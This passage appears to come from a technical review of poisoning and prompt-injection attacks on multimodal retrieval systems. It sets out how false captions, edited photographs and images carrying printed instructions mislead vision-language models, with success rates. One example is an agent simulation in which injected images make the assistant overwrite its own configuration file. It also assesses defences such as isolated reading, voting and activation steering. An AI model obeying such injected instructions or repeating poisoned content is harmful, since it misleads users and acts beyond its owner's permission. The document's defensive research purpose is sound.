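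Readable instructions transferred better. Images optimised for tool calls on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another test, the attacker prepared the text on one document and question and used it with a different document and question on the same model, which worked in 30% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 56% with Gemini. Not knowing the question reduced the attacker's original success rate by at least a third, and not having access to the target model reduced it by more than half.

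The effect of simple defences varied by model. Telling the model to treat text in images as data lowered the success rate for tool calls to 11% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 14% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only to 36% with GPT-5.5. Blurring the image by reducing and restoring its resolution lowered the rate to 4% with GPT-5.5 but left it at 57% with Gemini. The most consistent defence was to have another model transcribe the image and give the target model the transcript with a warning that it was untrusted. This lowered the rate to 21% for GPT-5.5, 6% for Claude and 5% for Gemini. Chen, Tsai and colleagues optimised the images against undefended models only, so an attacker who adapted the images to a defence would probably do better.

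They also tested images together with typed text in a simulation of OpenClaw, an assistant program that can act on its owner's computer. The simulation connected the program to a public chat channel, and the program surrounds messages from strangers with warnings. Typed instructions alone made Gemini 3.1 Pro overwrite one of the program's configuration files in 32% of cases, but never made GPT-5.5 do so. Adding an optimised image raised the rates to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% for GPT-5.5. A retrieved entry can also combine a caption and a picture, so an operator who tests captions alone may underestimate the risk.

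### From a user's image to a retrieved entry

No system in these studies retrieved an entry with an instruction in its image. Shereen and colleagues came closest with the printed pages meant to make a system refuse every question, but those pages failed at both retrieval and generation. However, they may not have contained explicit instructions, and the commercial models tested in 2026 read text in images much better than that study's small generators.

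An instruction inside an entry can reach the model only if the entry is still retrieved after the instruction is added. Many of the fixed instructions in the text-only shopping pipeline failed at this step. Writing on a photograph might change its image vector less than an added sentence changes the vector of a short product description, though this would need testing for each retriever.

The attacker would also get less feedback. A contributor to a public archive may be able to question the system afterwards, but adding 1,600 versions of one picture would be slow and conspicuous. Preparing the entry on another model or with a guessed question is more realistic, so the transfer rates of 20% to 56% are a better starting point for estimating this risk than the direct rates of 47% to 85%. Even the transfer rates apply only if the entry is retrieved and the archive's generator has a tool the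 attacker would want it to call.

In the extraction study, the attacker receives the system's reply. If the instruction to disclose information is instead in a retrieved entry, the reply goes to whoever asked the question, and the attacker needs another way to collect it. Jica and colleagues argue that an image could also work when an innocent person submits it, but they did not test this, and they note that the attacker would lose the feedback that guides the search.

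The retrieved image's position in the prompt may matter as much as any of this. Chen, Tsai and colleagues always placed the image in the user's part of the prompt. They expect the attack to be weaker when the image arrives as tool output, because developers train models to give tool output less authority. If they are right, an operator could gain some protection by moving retrieved entries from the user's message into tool output. Running the same images in both positions would test this.

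## False text and false images: how VLMs and text-only models differ

An attacker can deceive a text-only generator only with text, but can deceive a VLM with images as well. Images could also give a VLM something to check the text against, though published experiments show little evidence that this protects VLM generators. When all the retrieved entries contain the same false claim, VLMs repeat it nearly every time, much as text-only models do. The clearest differences arise earlier, during retrieval, where a false sentence helps the attacker only if the system searches the entries' text.

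### Five false texts per question

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) presented what they call the first attack that corrupts a retrieval system's knowledge base. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds five texts to the knowledge base. In the harder of their two settings, the attacker cannot read the knowledge base, inspect or query the retriever, or query the language model.

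Each poisoned text has to meet the same retrieval and generation conditions as an entry in PoisonedEye. Zou and colleagues state the second one strictly: the model must give the false answer *R* to the question *Q* when the poisoned text *P* is its only context, or

LLM(*Q*, *P*) = *R*.

Zou and colleagues reason that a text that produces the false answer when the generator reads it alone is also more likely to do so beside other texts. The text must also be retrieved, and the two conditions can conflict, since a text identical to the question would match it perfectly but contain no answer. They therefore build each text from two parts, one for retrieval and one for the false answer. This is easy with text because two passages placed end to end still form one entry, and both the retriever and the generator read all of it.

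On Natural Questions, with about 2.7 million genuine texts in the collection, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions in the black-box setting. None of five other attacks reached 70%. The 2025 conference version of *PoisonedRAG* reports 90% as its general result. Adding false texts may not be hard, since Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

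These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the eight models included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, both from 2023, and later attackers need fewer texts. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes AuthChain, a text-only attack that adds a single document. Across six language models, it succeeded more often than earlier attacks, including on questions that require linking several facts. With five texts, an attacker may fill all the space for retrieved text in the generator's prompt. A high success rate then shows that the model answers from the texts it is given, but not how it weighs false evidence against true evidence.

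### False text beside a picture

*POISONED-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same two conditions to image-text pairs. The attack is now called MRAG-Corrupter, but the figures here come from the March 2025 version. The user submits an image with a question, each database entry is an image with a text, and the retriever compares the two pairs. The attacker adds five pairs per query, and the generator receives the top three retrieved pairs.

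The attack has two versions. In the mismatched version, which Liu and colleagues call dirty-label, the attacker pairs a false text with the same picture that the user will submit. In the matched version, called clean-label, the attacker uses an image generator to make a picture that fits the false text, then adds a perturbation that moves the pair closer to the user's query. The mismatched version needs no access to the retriever, but the attacker must have the user's exact picture. An attacker could plausibly have a manufacturer's product photograph, but not a snapshot that a visitor has just taken of a lighthouse.

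Liu and colleagues tested 50 queries from each of two collections, InfoSeek (481,782 pairs) and OVEN (335,135 pairs). In InfoSeek, the model has to give facts about what a picture shows, and in OVEN it has to identify what the picture shows. The table shows percentages averaged over eight VLMs. "Places taken" is the share of the three retrieved entries that were poisoned.

| Collection | Version | Places taken | Attacker's answer | Correct answer | Correct before the attack |
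|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | Mismatched | 100 | 98 | 2 | 94 |
| InfoSeek | Matched | 97 | 90 | 6 | 94 |
| OVEN | Mismatched | 100 | 94 | 4 | 81 |
| OVEN | Matched | 95 | 86 | 11 | 81 |

The 98% on InfoSeek is close to PoisonedRAG's 97% on Natural Questions. This is not a controlled comparison, because the models, questions and collections differ, but it does show that the ability to process images gave these VLMs no obvious protection. The eight VLMs included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each of which gave the attacker's answer to the mismatched pairs in at least 92% of cases.

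The OVEN result is more informative than the InfoSeek result because the user's picture can contradict the false texts. For example, the picture might show the White House while three retrieved texts call it Buckingham Palace. A model that checked the texts against the picture should resist the attack much better on OVEN than on InfoSeek, where an error such as a false founding date wouldn't conflict with the picture. Yet the attacker's success rate was only four points lower on OVEN. Some models may have missed the contradiction because they didn't recognise the subject.

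The text contained the false claim in both versions. Liu and colleagues chose not to manipulate pixels to steer the answer because they considered the existing methods for unknown VLMs too resource-intensive or too weak. The picture evidently did not need to illustrate the false claim, since the mismatched pairs, which used genuine pictures, did at least as well as the matched ones.

Because poisoned pairs filled all three places, this experiment has the same limitation as a text-only attack that fills the prompt. In another test, only one of the three pairs was poisoned. The genuine entries made the mismatched attack less effective, but its false text still succeeded in 54% of cases on InfoSeek and 78% on OVEN.

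### Why PoisonedRAG failed in a multimodal system

Liu and colleagues also ran PoisonedRAG against their system, with a generated picture attached to each text. On InfoSeek, the poisoned entries made up 5% of the retrieved entries and never produced the false answer. On OVEN, they made up 29% and produced the false answer in 2% of cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that methods for poisoning one kind of input do not carry over to systems that use both text and images, because the poisoned entries are hard to retrieve.

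The comparison put PoisonedRAG at a disadvantage, however, because PoisonedRAG generated its false texts from the typed question alone, and a question such as "Which building is this?" gives almost no information without the picture. Liu and colleagues' own matched attack, without its perturbation, is built in nearly the same way, except that the model writing the text could see the user's picture. That variant took 31% of the places on both collections and succeeded in 28% of cases on InfoSeek and 22% on OVEN. Much of PoisonedRAG's failure therefore probably came from missing information about the query, and less from any weakness of text as a carrier.

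A smaller test, with 20 queries from InfoSeek, had the retriever search with only the user's picture or only the question. With the picture alone, the mismatched attack's success fell from 100% to 85% and the matched attack's from 95% to 60%. With the question alone, success fell to 40% for the mismatched attack and 75% for the matched one. The mismatched pairs were thus retrieved mostly because of the copied picture. Neither kind of search is a usable remedy, since accuracy without an attack dropped from 95% to 35% with the picture alone and to 15% with the question alone.

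### Changing the metadata and leaving the picture alone

MM-MEPA, the attack in *Hidden in the Metadata*, changes no pixels at all. The attacker writes only the caption, tags or other description attached to a picture, as a contributor might in an archive that controls its images but lets the public describe them. The attack works because the retriever reads this text. For a question vector *q*, an image vector *u* and a caption vector *t*, the score is

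*S* = α (*q* · *u*) + (1 − α)(*q* · *t*),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the picture. The attacker cannot change *u*, so the only way to raise the score is a caption closer to the question. A second requirement, *u* · *t* ≥ τ, keeps the caption similar enough to the picture to pass a consistency check.

The value of α determines whether a false caption can change the ranking of the tourist office's entries. The photograph of the red lighthouse has an image similarity of 0.29 to the visitor's question, and the harbour view has 0.25. Suppose the lighthouse caption has a text similarity of 0.60 and an attacker rewrites the harbour caption to reach 0.80. With α = 0.5, the harbour view ranks first, with a score of 0.525 against 0.445. With α = 1, the lighthouse ranks first, 0.29 to 0.25, because captions no longer affect the score.

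The experiments used 230 MultimodalQA questions and 2,511 from WebQA, with one false caption per question and no reranker. The generator received one entry on MultimodalQA and two on WebQA. These are the results for two of the four retrievers, in percent:

| Dataset | Retriever | Right entry found before the attack | False caption retrieved | Success with BLIP-2 | Success with LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
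| MultimodalQA | CLIP | 96.5 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 40.1 |
| MultimodalQA | SigLIP | 15.2 | 86.5 | 91.6 | 73.3 |
| WebQA | CLIP | 66.1 | 89.1 | 64.5 | 52.4 |
| WebQA | SigLIP | 15.7 | 11.4 | 25.4 | 24.2 |

The paper's headline success rate of 91% comes from the second row. SigLIP found the right entry for only 15.2% of those questions even before the attack, so few operators would have deployed it. The CLIP rows are a better indication of how the attack would affect a system in use. The other two retrievers, FLAVA and OpenCLIP, gave results similar to CLIP's under attack.

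This study counts the generator's answer as a success if it appears anywhere in the false caption. This standard is loose because a short answer can match one of the caption's many words by accident. In three of the four rows, BLIP-2's success rate is higher than the share of questions for which the system retrieved the false caption, and in the last row the gap is 14 points. If both percentages cover the same questions, at least 16% of the answers given without the false caption in that row still counted as successes.

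Accuracy is a more reliable measure here. With CLIP and LLaVA on MultimodalQA, it fell from 59.6% to 41.3%. The false caption apparently accompanied the genuine picture, so the poisoned entry still contained the right evidence. If accuracy stayed at 59.6% on the questions for which the false caption was not retrieved, it must have been about 14% on the rest. This rough estimate suggests that LLaVA usually based its answer on the false caption rather than the picture.

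On WebQA, a second entry could have corrected the first, and the generator still received at least one correct entry for 52.8% of the questions. LLaVA's accuracy nevertheless fell from 38.3% to 7.9%. Even if all its correct answers were to questions with a correct entry in the prompt, LLaVA answered at most 15% of those questions correctly.

### A false caption on a blank picture

MM-PoisonRAG seems at first to show the opposite. To test whether text alone could poison the system, Ha and colleagues attached their false captions to several kinds of picture. They used LLaVA as the generator and the same 125 MultimodalQA questions as in their other local attacks. All figures are percentages.

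| Picture with the false caption | Retrieved, retriever alone | Attacker's answer, retriever alone | Retrieved, reranker with captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Genuine | 43.2 | 4.8 | 28.0 |
| Generated to fit the caption | 36.0 | 22.4 | 55.2 |

A false caption on a blank picture was never retrieved. Ha and colleagues take this as evidence that an attacker must change the picture as well as the text. That is true of their system because CLIP compares the question only with the image vector, which amounts to setting α to 1 in MM-MEPA's formula. A blank picture has the same vector whether its caption is true, false or missing.

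The generator has no effect on the poisoned recall of 0%, because it never receives the poisoned entry. The false answers to six of the 125 questions (4.8%) must therefore be coincidences. Since the generator never saw the false text, this row is not evidence that VLM generators resist it.

Two other controls, a noisy copy of the genuine picture and an unrelated photograph, also had zero recall. But their rows are identical in all twelve values, which suggests a copying error in at least one row.

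### When the picture is genuine and the caption false

In the row for the genuine picture, the false caption is paired with an exact copy of that picture. The copy has the same image vector as the original, so the retriever cannot distinguish the two entries. The false caption came first for 43.2% of the questions, and recall of the genuine entry fell from 83.2% to 48.0%, although Ha and colleagues state that none of the text-only variants reduced retrieval.

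Accuracy was 60.0% after the attack, slightly higher than before, and the attacker's answer was no more common than with a blank picture. LLaVA received the poisoned entry for 54 questions, but the caption apparently did not affect its answers.

One explanation is that LLaVA relied more on the picture than the caption, and the other is that this system passed only pictures to the generator. Ha and colleagues describe the generator's input as image-text pairs, which supports the first explanation. MM-MEPA's results support the second. Its experiment used a LLaVA generator on the same dataset and explicitly included the captions in the generator's input. It apparently also paired false captions with genuine pictures, and accuracy fell by 18 points. If the second explanation is right, captions in MM-PoisonRAG influenced the reranker but not the answer, and the false answers came from the generated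 pictures.

LLaVA certainly processed the captions when reranking, because the reranking prompt includes them. When both entries had the same picture, it chose the genuine caption for 73 questions and the false one for 35. When the false caption came with a generated picture that matched it, LLaVA chose that entry for 69 questions. An earlier inference was that false captions do well in reranking because attackers write them to fit the question, but these figures suggest that the picture must also agree with the caption. A VLM reranker seems to give some weight to that agreement, which a text-only reranker cannot do. This protects against false captions only when the picture is fixed, because an attacker who can change the picture can generate one that matches.

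The attacks so far differ in where the false claim is and in what the search compares:

| Attack | Query | Search compares the query with | Carrier of the false claim | Entries added per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Text | Text | Text | 5 |
| MRAG-Corrupter, mismatched | Picture and text | Picture and text | Text | 5 |
| MM-MEPA | Text | Picture and caption | Caption | 1 |
| MM-PoisonRAG, black-box local | Text | Picture | Picture and caption | 1 |
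| Vis-Poison | Text | Picture, or a generated caption | Picture | 1 |

Success rates from different rows are weak evidence of whether false text or false images are more likely to mislead a generator, because almost everything else also differs between rows.

### The same passage as text and as a picture

Studies of knowledge conflict control these factors better. They give a model evidence that contradicts its closed-book answer, or two pieces of evidence that contradict each other, and record which one it follows.

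*SegSub* (2025) creates such conflicts by editing pictures in three kinds of test. In the first, the edit removes the object that the question asks about, so the model should say that it lacks information. In the second, the edited picture contradicts what the model learned in training, and the correct answer follows the picture. The third pairs an original picture with an edited one, which makes the question unanswerable. This resembles a collection that holds both a genuine photograph and an edited copy. All three tests put the conflicting evidence in pictures, so they do not measure whether a model prefers pictures or text.

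Earlier research mostly found that VLMs favour text over images. Lee and colleagues cite several such studies, including one from 2025 by Deng and colleagues, who called the tendency "blind faith in text". These studies generally compared a photograph with a sentence, which differ in content as well as format. For example, a sentence can state that a lighthouse is green, but to learn this from a photograph the model has to find the lighthouse and judge its colour.

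Lee and colleagues' comparison of a passage with a picture of the same words avoids this problem. For each form they measured the following rate *F*, the share of questions to which the model gave the passage's answer three times out of three. That answer always contradicted the model's closed-book answer, but it was not always false. Where the closed-book answer was wrong, the passage gave the correct one. They then computed

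*G* = 100 × (*F*(picture) − *F*(text)) / (*F*(picture) + *F*(text)).

A positive *G* means that the model followed the picture more often. The measure is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how often a model followed either form. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the picture by 2.5 to 1 on ConflictQA, which gives a score of 42.86. Rates of 90% and 36% would produce that score, as would rates of 10% and 4%.

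The preference was weaker on NQ-Swap, a second dataset, which takes real passages and replaces only the name that answers the question. The ratio there was 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and below 1.1 for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o followed the picture somewhat more often on ConflictQA and the text somewhat more often on NQ-Swap. The difference stayed small for most of the open models.

The two LLaVA-1.6 models preferred text on NQ-Swap too, where the smaller one followed the text twice as often as the image. This may be because the smaller model is bad at reading small print in images. LLaVA is the generator in both MM-PoisonRAG and MM-MEPA, so the strong effect of false captions in MM-MEPA may partly reflect the use of an older model family, although MRAG-Corrupter's mismatched pairs also worked on commercial models.

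In a retrieval test with one correct passage among irrelevant ones, the irrelevant passages also distracted models less when the correct passage was shown as a picture. A false passage shown as a picture might gain the same advantage, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. In a separate test, models complied with harmful requests more often when the requests were turned into pictures, by 7 percentage points on average. Those requests came from the user, so the result concerns refusals, not how much models rely on evidence.

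### When a picture and a passage disagree

Lee and colleagues also gave the models a picture and a text at once, each with a different false answer. The model's closed-book answer was correct, so the model had three answers to choose from. The table shows how often the model followed the picture, as a percentage of the cases in which it consistently followed either the picture or the text. These percentages are calculated from the published *G* scores as (100 + *G*) / 2.

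| Model | ConflictQA, picture first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-Swap, picture first | NQ-Swap, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90 | 92 | 52 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51 | 82 | 52 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 40 | 53 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 87 | 67 | 65 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3 | 79 | 26 | 61 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (34B) | 9 | 7 | 34 | 28 |

For many models, the order of the sources mattered more than whether a source was text or a picture. On ConflictQA, InternVL3-8B almost always followed the text when the text came second, and usually followed the picture when the picture did. Reversing the order changed which source the model favoured for eight of the thirteen models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. Of the eight on ConflictQA, all but GPT-4o favoured whichever source came last.

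The preferences were also much stronger on ConflictQA. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because its two false passages are entirely different texts, while those in NQ-Swap differ only in the inserted name. A single model's preference can therefore vary by dataset: Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the picture nearly always on ConflictQA but only about half the time on NQ-Swap.

A retrieval system's prompt template and ranking determine the order of its evidence. If a template puts all captions after all pictures, a false caption might have more influence because it comes last, at least with the Qwen and InternVL models. The text-only shopping pipeline had the opposite bias, since its generator favoured products near the top of the list. That task involved ten products rather than two contradictory passages, so neither result predicts the other. An operator would have to test their own template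 with the model they use.

Pictures of text and photographs may also affect models differently. In Vis-Poison, edited photographs overrode correct closed-book answers in most cases, consistent with the general finding that models follow pictures against their own knowledge. But Vis-Poison did not compare the photographs with captions stating the same false details, so it remains unknown whether a photograph of a green lighthouse persuades a current model more than the sentence "the lighthouse is green."

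### The missing comparison

The question of whether VLMs and text-only models differ under attack combines two effects. Let *a*\* be the attacker's answer. The effect of the carrier on one VLM is

*P*(*a*\* | VLM, claim in picture) − *P*(*a*\* | VLM, claim in text),

and the effect of turning a language model into a VLM is

*P*(*a*\* | VLM, claim in text) − *P*(*a*\* | its language model, claim in text).

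Lee and colleagues measured a version of the first, outside a poisoned retrieval system. None of the studies discussed here measured the second. Measuring it would require no new models, because developers usually build a VLM from an existing language model and often publish both. The VLM processes text with the language model's layers, but training on images usually changes those layers and may also change how the model treats a passage that contradicts what it learned.

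A direct test inside a retrieval system would present one false claim as a caption, a picture of the caption and an edited photograph. It would first put each version in the same place in the prompt, which removes the effect of retrieval, and also give the caption to the text-only model. It would then run the full search. Both steps are necessary because, as with Vis-Poison, success depends on whether the system retrieves the false item and whether the item then misleads the model. A caption that is easy to retrieve could therefore succeed as often as a picture that is more likely to mislead the model. None of these studies ran such a test.

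The table lists what the experiments measured and what remains an inference from them.

| Difference | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A search that compares only pictures ignores false captions | Measured | Ha and colleagues: 0% poisoned recall with a blank picture |
| A search that also reads captions retrieves them | Measured | *Hidden in the Metadata*: 40.4% on MultimodalQA with CLIP |
| A VLM reranker prefers a genuine caption to a false one on the same picture | Measured for LLaVA only | Ha and colleagues: 73 questions to 35 |
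| Some VLMs follow a passage that contradicts their closed-book answer more often as a picture than as text | Measured outside a poisoned retrieval system | Lee and colleagues: up to 2.5 times as often |
| The order of picture and text can reverse a VLM's preference | Measured outside a poisoned retrieval system | Lee and colleagues: 8 of 13 models on ConflictQA |
| VLM generators believe false text about as readily as text-only ones | Inferred | Similar success rates in Zou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, with different models and questions |
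| A caption usually outweighs a genuine picture beside it | Inferred, for LLaVA | The fall in accuracy in *Hidden in the Metadata* |
| Printing a false claim in a picture makes a poisoned entry more persuasive | Inferred | Lee and colleagues, who did not poison a retrieval system |
| Training on images makes a language model easier or harder to deceive with text | Unknown | None of these studies compares a VLM with its own language model |

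## IRAG and other defences built for these systems

When a generator receives several entries in one prompt, each can affect how it interprets the others. One poisoned entry can then spoil the answer even when the right photograph is in the same prompt, as happened in the full-access attack by Ha and colleagues. According to *Vis-Poison*, IRAG, a defence that Ruikun Luo and three co-authors presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, isolates the retrieved image-text entries from one another to reduce the influence of poisoned text. The IRAG paper's title calls this "hazard separation".

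The approach has a precedent in RobustRAG, a 2024 defence for text-only systems. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) describes it as isolating the retrieved texts and then aggregating the results. The simplest version of the approach retrieves and reranks as usual, then runs the generator once for each entry, with only the question and that entry in the prompt. It sets aside the runs in which the entry did not answer the question and combines the remaining answers, for example by a vote. An instruction to disregard the other photographs has no effect because the prompt contains no others.

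### Three entries and a vote

Suppose the tourist office's generator receives three entries for the question about the lighthouse at Port Ellery. Entry A is the close-up of the red lighthouse, and entry C is the harbour view with the small red tower. Entry F is poisoned and shows a convincing green lighthouse, with a caption placing it at Port Ellery. The example uses a plain majority vote to illustrate the general approach, not IRAG's own rule.

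| Entries that reach the generator | Separate answers | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, F | Red, red, green | Red, 2 to 1 |
| A, D (stone cottage), F | Red, no answer, green | Tie |
| A, F, G (also poisoned) | Red, green, green | Green, 2 to 1 |
| D, E (plate of mussels), F | No answer, no answer, green | Green, unopposed |

In the first row, separate reading recovers the right answer because two genuine entries show the colour. In the third, it fails because the attacker's entries outnumber the genuine ones. The last row probably shows the most common problem for a small archive, which may have only one photograph that answers the question, or none. Requiring two matching answers would make the system withhold its reply here, but also whenever its only evidence was a single genuine photograph.

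The vote also allows a guarantee of a limited kind. Suppose that without an attack *m* entries give the right answer and at most *w* agree on any one wrong answer. Each poisoned entry that enters a shortlist of fixed length pushes out one genuine entry, so at worst it removes one right vote and adds one wrong vote. After *k* poisoned entries, there are at least *m* − *k* right votes and at most *w* + *k* for any wrong answer. The right answer therefore still wins if

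*m* − *w* > 2*k*.

The system can withstand three poisoned entries when seven of ten votes are right and none are wrong. If only two of three votes are right, it is not guaranteed to withstand even one, because F might displace C instead of the stone cottage. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an aggregation method with provable robustness for text-only systems.

The argument depends on a poisoned entry displacing only one other, which is true for a pointwise reranker because it scores each entry separately. A listwise reranker processes all candidates together, so one poisoned entry could change the order of the rest and push out several genuine entries. Isolating entries at the generator would not restore the ones already pushed out.

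### What separate reading would change

Reading each retrieved entry separately should help most against the full-access attack. If the system did this with WebQA's two entries and treated an apology as no answer, its final answer would come from the genuine image. An attacker could then optimise the adversarial image to produce a definite false answer, which would at least force a tie.

It would not help against the five poisoned entries that filled the whole shortlist, or on MultimodalQA, where the generator receives only one entry, so there is nothing to aggregate.

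Separate reading might even make edited photographs slightly more effective. Adding two mostly irrelevant pictures to the prompt made *Vis-Poison* slightly less successful, probably by distracting the model, and separate reading removes this distraction. If the irrelevant pictures gave no answer, the edited photograph would win the vote whenever it misled the generator by itself. *Vis-Poison* did not test this, but it follows from how the votes are counted.

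The defence also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. For example, a question that compares two pictures can't be answered from either one alone. A system could use an ordinary joint prompt for such questions, but they would then be unprotected. Reading errors also weaken the vote. Suppose the generator reads each genuine entry correctly 83.6% of the time, the average in *Vis-Poison*. If the errors are independent, two such entries would both give the right answer in about 70% of cases. In another 27%, only one would, and a convincing poisoned entry could tie the vote.

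The extra computation is moderate. Three images use the same number of visual tokens whether they share one prompt or are split across three, and the system can run the three prompts in parallel. However, it has to process the instructions and the question three times, generate three short answers and combine them.

### Choosing between memory, text and pictures

Eletter and colleagues tested a related idea that isolates kinds of evidence instead of individual entries. Their system writes three candidate answers: one from the model's memory alone, one from the retrieved text, and one from that text plus an image. It then chooses between them.

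An obvious method is to pick the answer that most resembles the other two. If sim(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*) measures how similar two answers are in wording, the system chooses

*a*\* = arg max Σ sim(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*),

where the sum runs over the other two answers. The weakness is that two of the three candidates depend on the same text. If that text is false, both may repeat the falsehood and outvote the answer from memory. A vote protects against an error only if the voters do not share it.

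The group's preferred method, Field-Selector, asks a language model to rate the retrieved text and propose one of the candidates. If the rating is "conflicting", "weak" or "suspicious", a fixed rule discards the proposal and returns the answer from memory. Otherwise the system uses the proposed candidate. The group calls this source-aware, but "source" means memory, text or image, and the method does not verify who contributed an entry.

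The benchmark has 110 questions, mostly requests for facts about people, events and products. Each is tested in 16 combinations of text and image. The text is true or false, and the image is either clean or one of seven misleading kinds, such as one with a false caption, a swapped picture or a printed falsehood. A language model compares each answer with trusted evidence and gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support, 0.25 for an uncertain verdict and 0 for no support. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The balanced score averages the scores with true and false text.

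| Method | Balanced score |
|---|---|
| Text and image together, no defence | 0.699 |
| A yes-or-no check of the evidence, then a choice among the three candidates | 0.794 |
| Judging the text alone (TextTrust) | 0.800 |
| Field-Selector | 0.816 |

Without a defence, the score was 0.908 with true text and 0.490 with false text. The score with true text was high even though seven of the eight image conditions behind it were misleading, so misleading images evidently did little damage when the text was true. This does not contradict *Vis-Poison*, where the picture was the only evidence, because text can answer the questions used here.

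TextTrust uses neither images nor candidate answers, yet it achieved about 86% of Field-Selector's improvement, so most of the benefit came from recognising bad text. The remaining difference of 1.5 points could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 3.6 points. Field-Selector's judge also receives no image pixels, only the caption and similar fields, so an edited photograph can affect its decision only by influencing the candidate answer.

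The balanced score also gives false text as much weight as true text, which suits a stress test better than a normal collection. Field-Selector's gains over the undefended system in the two halves add up to 23.4 points. If it lost 5 points with true text (an invented figure), it would have gained 28.4 with false text and would be worth using only if more than about 15% of questions retrieved false text. The method also needs three candidate answers and another model call for each question, while an ordinary system needs one answer.

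The fallback depends on what the model learned in training. GPT-4o-mini may well have learned when Tokyo Disneyland opened, one of the paper's examples, but no model has learned the colour of an invented lighthouse. For a private archive, the fallback would often replace a false answer with a guess, so withholding the answer would be safer.

### ARGUS: steering a model back to its user

None of these methods changes how the generator treats an instruction inside an entry. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) try to do this in *ARGUS* by adjusting the generator's activations, the vectors its layers compute while it writes. The defence assumes an attacker who can alter an image, video or sound recording but has no access to the model's weights or the operator's prompt.

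To find the right adjustment, Lu and colleagues gave a model inputs that contained both a user's question and an injected instruction. They added either the answer to the user or the reply that the attacker wanted, and recorded the activation *a* at the last token. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, for each layer:

*P*(following the attacker) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where σ converts any number to a probability, and *w* and *b* come from the training. In most layers, the probes were right nearly 100% of the time.

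This alone would show only that the two cases look different inside the model. The group therefore moved the activations in the direction that the probe associates with following the user:

*a*′ = *a* − α *w* / ‖*w*‖.

Substituting this into the probe lowers the number inside σ by α‖*w*‖, so a larger α pushes the activation further to the user's side. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the adjustment worked best in layers 8 to 18. It made the model follow the injected instruction less often and the user's more often. Moving the activations the other way had the opposite effect, so the direction causally affects the model's behaviour.

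With a large enough α, the model stopped carrying out injected instructions. But its accuracy on the user's questions stayed below its level without an attack, and fell as α was raised further. Lu and colleagues suspect that the direction also carries some information the model needs for ordinary work. They found at least two independent directions that separated the two behaviours with over 95% accuracy, so it may be possible to choose a less harmful combination. ARGUS searches for one, adapts the strength to the input, switches on only when it detects an injection, and checks the result afterwards. The paper reports that the complete system stops such attacks almost perfectly while preserving most of the model's usefulness.

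ARGUS was tested on fairly easy cases. Each image had a block of black text on white attached to its side, and the test instruction asked for a set of random strings. The training instructions were different, so the defence had to generalise, but a real attacker would probably hide the text better and ask for something more plausible. Chen, Tsai and colleagues also class ARGUS among the studies that did not use a realistic user task. Operators need access to a model's activations to use ARGUS, so they cannot use it with commercial models available only through an interface.

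### Resisting an order, believing a lie

A false photograph contains no instruction for ARGUS to resist. If a visitor asks about a lighthouse and the generator reports the green paint shown in a poisoned picture, it is following the user's instruction. The probe should classify the generator's activation as following the user, and steering would push it further in that direction. A model that attends more faithfully to the question might even report the false detail more reliably.

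The results for different defences are hard to rank. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, concludes that the papers rarely measure the same thing. For example, ARGUS's main safety measure counts the injected instructions that a model carries out, while Eletter and colleagues score whether trusted evidence supports the answer. A model that ignored every injected instruction would get a perfect score on ARGUS's measure even if it repeated every false caption.

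Relevance scores also don't distinguish true content from false. Images of a red lighthouse and a green one are equally relevant to a question about its colour, so a better reranker would score them more equally. *VaccineRAG*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues, trains a model to judge how helpful each retrieved sample is before it answers. This targets unhelpful material, but a well-made falsehood looks helpful.

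A relevance threshold can undermine a vote. In the tourist office example, the harbour view scored 0.48 and the close-up 0.93. If the poisoned entry scores 0.95, a threshold of 0.5 keeps it and the close-up but discards the harbour view, which turns a two-to-one vote for red into a tie. An operator who plans to aggregate answers may therefore need a lower threshold than one who wants a short prompt.

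### Defences at the reranker

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) reranks passages by how stable their match with the question is, as well as by relevance. It applies small random disturbances to the comparison between a question and a passage, and each time computes gradients for a small, fixed set of the retriever's parameters. It then combines the retrieval score with two signals, how consistent these gradients are and how widely they scatter, to produce a new ranking. The method needs no training and doesn't change the text of the passages. An operator without access to the retriever's weights can compute the signals on a substitute model.

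ProGRank protects text-only systems against passages that attackers add or edit. The same idea might work for images, because a perturbation optimised for CLIP relies on the model's exact weights, while an ordinary photograph does not. It would probably miss plausible entries that an attacker makes without optimisation, since these also match the query without relying on exact weights. These were the entries that the VLM rerankers promoted in MM-PoisonRAG.

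*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that many defences still look for odd content, although recent poisoned texts are fluent and fit their collections well. Checking where entries come from avoids this difficulty, but the survey counts only four defences that begin when an entry is admitted, compared with 42 attacks that begin at the collection. It recommends judging entries by their origin, their behaviour across many queries, or their causal influence on the answer.

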